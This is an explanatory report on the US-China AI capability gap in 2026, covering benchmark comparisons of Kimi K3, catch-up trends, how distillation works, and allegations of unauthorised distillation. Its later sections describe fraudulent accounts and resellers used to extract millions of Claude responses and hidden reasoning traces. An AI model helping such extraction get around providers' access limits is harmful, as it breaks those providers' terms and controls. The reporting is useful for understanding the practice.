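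Moonshot's own list therefore did not show that K3 had caught up with Fable 5. The choice of benchmarks also favored K3. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35 benchmarks, and none tested cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

On 23 July the American and British testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, published a preliminary evaluation of K3's hacking skills. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The institutes also ran the 32-step network attack, where K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it in six and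 seven.

This evaluation shows a large gap in hacking, but it provides little evidence about K3 as a whole and can't refute a claim about coding or everyday office work. Even in cyber, the institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated K3's overall cyber capability from one benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

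Much of the gap was also very new. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had recorded ExploitBench scores of 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5, not far above K3's 32%. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second. Still, K3 seems to have been fairly close to the models Anthropic and OpenAI were selling in May and far behind those they released in June and July.

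People who used K3 for programming reached a similar view. In Lambert's *Open models recap*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect placed K3 at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for this work. Brand said it wrote simpler, more readable code than OpenAI's models but missed rare cases that they caught. K3 outscored Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

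Followers matched Fable 5 after 37 days on SemiAnalysis's composite, but after as many as 148 on the Progress Index. Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before Fable 5 was public, because a company can hardly pre-train and post-train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in 37 days. The lag between two releases may therefore be much shorter than the time a follower needs to reproduce an advance.

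scaling01 thought the leaders were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and that nobody would have talked about a Chinese catch-up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Anthropic did release Fable 5.1 about six weeks after K3's launch. Part of the apparent catch-up was therefore a matter of timing, although the delay still gave customers a real choice in July.

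### Does catch-up time halve?

SemiAnalysis makes the most definite claim that leads are getting shorter. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, it chose benchmarks that were difficult at the time, combined them into a score, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model. It reports that this time halved with each era.

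There is a good reason to change benchmarks, since old ones stop separating the top models and long software tasks would have defeated every model of 2023. But the method leaves only three intervals to compare, and each comes from a different set of tests, which SemiAnalysis chose partly by taste and popularity. The result also changes with reasonable choices about what counts as the leader and what counts as a match. If the first interval starts in March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, the months compare as follows:

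| Choice of models | Early scaling | Reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's main comparison | 17 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 leads the agent era instead of Opus 4.5 | 17 | 8.5 | 6 |
| The first R1 counts as matching o1-preview | 17 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Both changes | 17 | 4.3 | 6 |

The lag comes close to halving twice only in the first row. In the last two, it falls sharply once and then rises. There is a case for each choice. The first R1 scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's model on SemiAnalysis's composite, so the firm had grounds to wait for the May update. GPT-5.2 came out only 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the firm's own agent tests, but SemiAnalysis picked Opus as the start of the era because people found it better to use. GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2, and CAISI also found those two models similar.

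The leaders also began releasing models much more often. SemiAnalysis gives the average interval between their releases as 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each catch-up time by the interval for its era puts followers about 2.4 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second, and 2.9 or 3.6 in the third. This shows that some of the fall in catch-up time comes from both sides releasing models more often. The higher figures for the third era don't prove that followers are losing ground, because a modern release may be a smaller step than an old one.

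Counting from the end of training, rather than from public release, would lengthen the old lag more than the new one. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, while SemiAnalysis estimates that the comparable delay between Mythos and Fable 5 was about 114 days. This weakens one objection to the halving claim, that the public lag might look artificially short because leaders now spend time on safety testing before a release.

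The firm's account of a cycle is more convincing than its halving rule. A leader finds something new and jumps ahead, followers work out how it did it, and the gap closes until the next jump. If this account is right, the measured gap depends on when the analyst looks, and a line from the start of one cycle to the end of a later one will slope downwards even if leads are not getting shorter from cycle to cycle.

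### The gap since 2023

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has followed such a pattern on the ECI. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives approximate values:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | GPT-4 | Early open-weight models | About 26 |
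| January 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | About 9 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5 |

The early fall was more sudden than the first row suggests. Chinese developers had only just begun to publish large models in September 2023. In November 2023, the start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which was less than 9 points behind the original GPT-4 in Epoch AI's data. Most of the 26-point gap therefore disappeared almost as soon as Chinese companies started competing seriously. The gap was about as wide in November 2025, though it had narrowed and widened in between.

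The frontier sped up over this long period, so a gap in points doesn't convert reliably into time. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 3 points equal about two and a half months, 9 points nearly eight months, and 5 points a little over four months. K3 brought the gap back down but didn't close it.

A popular statistic suggests a much steeper decline. Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the top American model led the top Chinese one by more than 300 Arena points in May 2023 and by only 39 in March 2026. Arena calculates its points from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. On the standard Elo scale, the share of votes that the stronger model should win against the weaker one is:

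share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference in points. A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of the votes, and a 39-point lead about 56%. The narrowing is real, and it matters to companies selling chatbots, whose users can now barely tell the two models apart. But voters mostly judge fairly short answers, and the leaders' newest advantages are in long and difficult tasks. The report also gives the American model's lead as 2.7%, but that percentage means very little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

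Other measurements point to a steady or slightly wider gap after R1. The spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since. The pattern held on both public and private tests, which share no questions, so contamination of the public tests can't fully explain it. The analysis ended before K3, and including K3 and K3.1 Pro might change the result.

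Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. The average gap rose from about 7 ECI points to 8. Neither increase is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. But if the lag had kept halving, the 2026 estimate should have been clearly lower than the average for the previous three years.

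CAISI's trend lines for the US and China stay roughly eight months apart. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 read approximate scores off the chart and described the slopes as similar, which is consistent with a constant lag.

The best evidence that followers are gaining comes from the Intelligence Index. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster on it than American ones since about autumn 2025. On those trends, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February. Scores are capped at 100, which slows growth near the top, but Moonshot and Z.ai still had the faster peak growth after scaling01 corrected for that. But on the ECI, the national trend lines never cross. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without the estimated score for Mythos Preview, while Z.ai gained 16 and Moonshot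 14. The followers may be improving fastest at the coding and agent tasks that dominate the Intelligence Index. scaling01 also warned that singling out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies favours those that have recently been lucky.

Lambert had expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive, but said in July that it seemed to be shrinking. That is a fair reading of the summer of 2026. The gap may have started shrinking again in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag was the shortest of the four in the worked example. But this evidence rests on one company's releases, and Dborin's failed forecast for 3 December also came from extrapolating a shrinking gap. Fable 5.2's score of 368 will be a better test. If no open-weight model has matched it by 31 January 2027, its lead will have lasted longer than the 83-day median.

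## How does training on another model's answers work, and how much does it transfer?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can transfer most of the teacher's skill at mathematics and programming, often with far less computation than the student's developer would need to build that skill without it. Factual knowledge and breadth transfer less well. Researchers disagree about how much followers depend on distillation, because the best current models also need extensive reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

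### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to train a small neural network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, so that the resulting model needs less computation to run. Ordinary training gives a network only the right answer to each example. In distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times higher than the chance it gives to a carrot. These ratios contain information about which things resemble each other.

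The same idea works for words. Suppose a language model has to continue "After dinner she drank a cup of" and can choose only coffee, tea or gravel. The network gives each word a raw score z, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely words have more influence on the student.

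| Word | Teacher's raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 6 | 87.9% | 70.5% |
| tea | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| gravel | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(p, q) + w × H(correct answer, student's probabilities at T = 1)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities, and H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q equals p. The second part rewards the correct answer when it is known, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly small weight w. The factor T² compensates for the softening, which shrinks the adjustments by about the same factor.

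Suppose the student's softened probabilities are 60% for coffee and 20% each for tea and gravel. The cross-entropy is then 0.83, against a minimum of 0.71. Training raises the probabilities of coffee and tea and lowers that of gravel. If the student saw only the correct word, "coffee", training would lower tea and gravel equally, and the student wouldn't learn that tea is a more sensible mistake than gravel.

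On images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's probabilities cut its errors to 74, closing about 91% of the gap. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one parameter that kept its probability for 3 too low, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It must have learned the shape from the small probabilities that the large network gave to 3 on images of other digits.

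### What an API customer can copy

A customer who uses a model through an API usually gets only text. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) lists next-token probabilities among the things that companies hide. Training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities is also awkward when the two models are unrelated, because the loss compares probabilities over a shared vocabulary of tokens. Sequence-level distillation, described in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), needs only the teacher's written responses. The developer collects many of these and trains the student to predict them token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same procedure that developers use with answers written by people.

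Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers to call training on another model's answers synthetic data, since the original distillation technique doesn't work through an API. In principle, sampled text leads to the same result. A teacher that gives "coffee" an 88% probability will write it 88% of the time, so a student trained on enough samples will learn the right proportions. But "gravel" would appear only once in about 460 samples on average, whereas the teacher's probabilities show its score immediately.

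The kind of text matters too. Unlike a final answer alone, a reasoning trace shows the teacher's steps, including false starts and corrections. The leading American companies hide their models' full traces by default. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that followers have found ways to extract them, and that without the traces the data would be very hard to train on.

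Records of agents also include the commands that a model sends to software tools and the results that come back. A student model can learn from them, for example, what to do when a program fails its tests. Early in 2026, Lambert thought these records were the most valuable thing to copy from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because no other model was quite as good an agent. Plenty of models could already serve as teachers for mathematics.

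A teacher model can also grade answers instead of writing them. When DeepSeek built R1, it had its own V3 model compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times, and kept 66,000 clear preferences. DeepSeek used these to train a separate scoring model, which rewarded R1 for helpful answers during reinforcement learning. The student doesn't have to imitate the grader's text, but the developer needs a judgment for every attempt, which is expensive if the grader is a frontier model.

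### From imitating ChatGPT to copying reasoning

The first imitations of ChatGPT looked better than they were. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitators scored no better than the models they started from on tests of factual knowledge and programming, and adding more conversations didn't help. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without much time or expertise missed their mistakes.

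Narrow imitation worked much better. When the researchers trained the student on about 6,000 generated questions and answers in the style of one factual benchmark, its accuracy on that benchmark rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. They concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

By January 2025 the base models had improved, and reasoning traces had become available as a new kind of training text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces from R1. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only correct ones. It did not use reinforcement learning on the student models. The scores below are percentages. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice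 science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o's score of 9.3% on AIME. But the student scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. The smaller models could learn how to work through a mathematics problem more easily than they could store the chemistry or biology they needed.

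DeepSeek also tested whether a 32B model could reach the same level without a teacher, by giving a Qwen base model of that size more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled model's 72.6% and 62.1%. This is probably the best published evidence that a teacher's text alone can save a follower a lot of work, at least if the follower's model is fairly small.

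*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from another laboratory, reports test results that show what the 32B student did not learn. It compares the student with the version of Qwen2.5-32B that Alibaba tuned as an ordinary assistant. The two share a base model, so the differences between them come from later training.

| Test | Tuned by Alibaba | Tuned on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
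| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

R1 was good at chat, scoring 87.6 on AlpacaEval in DeepSeek's own tests, but the student was still poor at it. The training data explains much of this difference. Mathematics and programming made up about 92% of the tokens and general conversation about 6%, based on DeepSeek's figures for the number and average length of its samples. As with the imitations of ChatGPT, the student improved mainly where it had seen many examples.

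Careful selection of data can matter more than the strength of the teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports over 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning traces. The resulting 7B student beat DeepSeek's 7B student by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. Its 1.2 million training traces came from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that was a better teacher than R1 even though it was smaller and scored lower on the same benchmarks. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question helped a great deal, while filtering out doubtful answers made little difference.

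Distillation is now usually one step in a longer training process. For its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, mixed some reasoning traces into the last part of base training, fine-tuned on many more, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. Scores rose at every stage.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. Reinforcement learning is more like playing alone and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation combines the two approaches by having the student write its own answers and the teacher score each token.

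For a language model, the moves are tokens. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens in the same place. The reward for a token is:

reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gives "gravel" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 0.2%, the reward for writing "gravel" is about −4.6. If the student gives "coffee" 60% and the teacher gives it 88%, the reward for writing "coffee" is about +0.4. Averaged over everything the student might write, these rewards push it to match the teacher in the situations that its own writing leads to.

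The savings can be large. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results that Alibaba reported for Qwen3, in which reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation each followed a round of ordinary distillation:

| Training added | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |

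In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised an 8B model from 60% to 70% on AIME with about 77,000 prompts. It estimates that reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether generating that text is counted. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 400,000 prompts to two million. Neither figure includes the computation used to train the teacher, but a follower that uses somebody else's model doesn't have to train one.

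This method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so an ordinary API customer can't use it with a closed model. A follower can use it with an open-weight model or with models of its own. In *MOPD* (2026), Ma, Wei and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, used their own models. They made three copies of one Qwen model and used reinforcement learning to turn them into specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. Then they trained a single student, and each specialist graded the student's attempts in its subject. The student closed 91–95% of the gap to its teachers in all three subjects. Training on the specialists' text instead worked just as well for following instructions, but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering.

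The researchers then replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen model that was better at mathematics, and the student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 54.5% before training to 51.6% after it. With another version of the loss, training collapsed and the student solved less than 1% of the problems. The larger model would have written text so different from the student's that its grades were mostly penalties, which gave the student little information about how to improve.

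The teacher's guidance also becomes less reliable the further the student gets into its own attempt, a problem that *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls "supervision fidelity decay." This is a serious limitation for agents, whose attempts can be very long.

Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai have all adopted on-policy distillation, and it has clearly helped open models. But in Xiaomi's method the teachers are the developer's own specialist models, so these gains come from combining skills the developer already had. The gains would continue even if every American company closed its API.

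### How much computation does it save?

Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation probably lets a developer keep up with the leaders using several times less computing power, but not ten times less. He calls this a weak guess.

Ho first looked at models trained on R1's answers. They reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than models trained without such help, and their MATH scores with orders of magnitude less. Ho distrusted these results because they differed so much between the two tests, so he looked for cases where a model had kept around 95% of its performance across a broad range of tests.

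Whether R1's students meet that standard depends on the test. On MATH-500, 95% of R1's score is 92.4, which the 7B student exceeds with about a fifth of the 37 billion parameters R1 uses for each token. On GPQA, the threshold is 67.9, and even the 32B student misses it by almost six points. The students might have done better with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek deliberately left out. DeepSeek describes only fine-tuning on samples, though Ho believed the students had trained on R1's full probabilities. The results are therefore more relevant to what an API customer could do.

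Ho's broader evidence comes from Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models. Olmo 3 came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about six times fewer tokens, which for models of the same size means roughly six times less pre-training compute. Olmo 3 included many other improvements, so Ho treats six-fold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Olmo's best version scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with Qwen's 70.9%, but 57.5% on GPQA, compared with Qwen's 67.3%. The mini models run fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons, though the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall.

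Generating the teacher's answers also takes computation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo team spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating and filtering synthetic data. Training the first 32B reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 newer and faster chips, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The comparison is loose because the data also served a smaller model, but a developer that runs its own teacher may shift much of the computation from training to data generation instead of saving it.

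A follower that uses an API avoids that problem, since the teacher runs on the leader's chips. Lambert describes this as a way to turn money into extra computing power, which is attractive to a company that has funding but can't buy enough GPUs. The amounts of text involved are surprisingly affordable:

- **Distilling R1:** 804,745 samples × 5,355 tokens ≈ 4.3 billion tokens
- **Possibly available to MiniMax:** 10 million exchanges × 10,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens

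Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so the first amount would cost about $170,000 and the second $4 million. The number of exchanges comes from Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax, and the 10,000 tokens per exchange is Lambert's guess. The amount of new text may be far smaller than he guessed, because a coding agent resends much of the same conversation with each request. Still, Lambert thought that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens.

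Ho thinks a company that cares about only a few skills could make much more than a several-fold saving. For broad ability, he expects distillation to shrink a ten-fold disadvantage but not remove it.

### Would the followers fall behind without it?

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. He sees its main use as giving a model its first examples in a new area, such as the research-level physics problems of the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. Developers then go through a long process of generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning. He was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had said that Chinese companies distil during reinforcement learning and that this was becoming more important. Lambert answered that the strongest models are too expensive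 to use as graders at the scale of reinforcement learning, and that their grades would be too messy to help much.

He also doubts that followers need the best teacher. Fable 5, for instance, probably came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3. The Olmo and OpenThoughts teams both struggled to get better results from stronger models, and adding a new teacher's text can make a student worse for reasons nobody fully understands.

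Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that people had oversold the effect of distillation and that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. He points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could hire experts at home if they had to. Zyphra also distils from other models, because it is far cheaper than paying people. The big improvements come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. The difficult parts are building varied problems and reliable checks, and another model's written reasoning doesn't provide either.

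Millidge's best evidence is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME by reinforcement learning alone. R1, which was first fine-tuned on reasoning traces, reached 79.8%. R1-Zero's base model may already have absorbed other models' reasoning from the web, so DeepSeek tested this possibility with a small Qwen model from August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. Reinforcement learning took it to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned in the usual way. So a model can learn to reason without a teacher, although this one's score remained low.

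How much a follower needs a teacher seems to depend heavily on the size of its own model. With R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters, reinforcement learning alone almost matched R1's full training recipe. At 32 billion parameters it fell far short of distillation, and DeepSeek's early attempts with 7B and 16B models gave no meaningful improvement on AIME. A company with a very large base model, such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, could therefore probably do without a teacher more easily than a small laboratory.

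The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues the contrary. It accepts that Chinese developers have excellent researchers and strong base models, but argues that distillation lowers the cost of the expensive last step, turning a good base model into one that comes close to the frontier. Learning how to make a model a good agent takes many expensive experiments, and ordinary training on a teacher model's examples replaces some of them. Even if distillation contributes only a little to a model's total ability, it could then account for much of the model's advantage over American open models, whose developers may not legally train on GPT or Claude outputs. Thinking Machines, for instance, started fine-tuning its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

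Sequoia offers no measurement of this saving, and it wants American companies to sell such access legally. But Sequoia, Lambert and Millidge all think that a teacher is most useful at the start of post-training, though they disagree about how much time and money it saves there. DeepSeek's 32B experiment supports Sequoia, since the distilled model did much better than the one trained without a teacher. But the experiment is almost two years old, and it tested competition mathematics, science questions and short programs instead of the long agent tasks where the leaders' advantage is now greatest. On those tasks a follower has to do more of the work itself, so a teacher probably saves it some months of experiments at the beginning and less after that.

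### Can a student pass its teacher?

The distillation loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so imitation alone gives no reason to expect the student to be better than the teacher. A student can still outperform its teacher if its training includes something that the teacher's average answer lacks.

A student can train on better answers than its teacher usually gives if developers keep only the teacher's correct answers. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on average, but given 64 attempts at each, it solves 90% of them at least once. Combining teachers also helps. When Xiaomi used the MOPD method on its 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash, the student beat the specialist teacher on five of seven benchmarks, though never by more than 1.8 points. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) notes that the method can also include ordinary rewards for correct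 answers, which don't depend on the teacher.

The clearest way for a student model to surpass its teacher is more reinforcement learning after distillation. Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from their distilled Qwen student. On a scale where the student before distillation scores 0 and the original teachers score 1, the distilled student scored 0.94 and the new specialists averaged 1.03.

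Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. He therefore rejects the claim that Chinese models could never pass American ones because they are trained on the American models' answers, although he thinks they are unlikely to do so. Frontier companies can keep a stronger model private and use it to generate training data for the models they sell. A follower that trains on the answers of the models sold may therefore be learning from the leader's best model only indirectly.

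## Did DeepSeek and other Chinese developers train on American models' outputs?

Some Chinese developers certainly did. Alibaba researchers have described in a paper how they trained small Qwen models on text from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies allege that Chinese companies took far more, extracting billions of tokens from American models through accounts that hid who was using them. The accusers have published counts and conclusions but very few of the records behind them, so outsiders can't tell how much of this text went into the models the companies released. The public evidence is not enough to support the claim that training on American models' outputs is the main reason China has caught up.

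US officials call the practice adversarial distillation. A more neutral name is unauthorised distillation, meaning distillation that breaks the teacher model's terms of service or access limits.

### DeepSeek and R1

The first accusations came within days of R1's release in January 2025. Bloomberg reported that in late 2024 Microsoft had noticed people it believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, then told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models, but gave no details. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI also declined to give details, saying only that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" American models. Nolan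 noted that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper along with DeepSeek's exchanges with the referees. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. They acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on the web, including any AI-written text already there. DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

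Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably didn't need them. R1-Zero's mathematics scores, which came from reinforcement learning alone, also support this view. The evidence shows that DeepSeek could have built R1 without OpenAI's reasoning, but doesn't prove that it did.

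DeepSeek's denial is also fairly narrow, covering reasoning examples from one company's models. It would still be true if DeepSeek had used GPT-4 to write ordinary chat examples, or another company's model to grade answers. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, mentions a separate claim by some developers that the updated R1 of 2025 drew on Google's Gemini. The denial doesn't address that claim.

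### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's counts

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times, an internal review at OpenAI suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that masked where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect outputs automatically. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, said Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". The reported contents of the memo don't establish that DeepSeek was built this way, because they concern how its staff got access to OpenAI's models, mostly after R1, and include little about what went into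 R1 itself.

Eleven days later, Anthropic made more specific allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's response. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies had allegedly gone through resellers. On 10 June, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

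| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

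DeepSeek, the company most people associate with distillation, accounts for less than 1% of the February total. MiniMax's count is nearly 90 times DeepSeek's. At the average rate Anthropic alleges, the Alibaba operators would have passed DeepSeek's total in under six hours.

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train the small models distilled from R1, and at least 264,000 of V3's judgments to build R1's scoring model. So 150,000 exchanges would be a modest supplement to DeepSeek's own data, although a few thousand good examples can be useful in a new area. The counts are also minimums, because they include only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models.

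Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. If Anthropic has described this evidence accurately, it is good grounds for saying who sent the requests, but nobody outside the company has checked it. SCSP describes the figures as the provider's allegations, not independently verified counts.

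The purpose of the requests is harder to establish. Engineers at a rival company also use Claude to write code, or to compare its answers with their own model's on thousands of questions. Anthropic argues that the pattern is evidence of distillation, because coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. That argument is persuasive for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges but less conclusive for a total as small as DeepSeek's, though asking Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria does look like preparation for reinforcement learning.

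When Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* reported on the February claims, none of the three companies had issued an official statement countering them. Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

### The White House and Kimi K3

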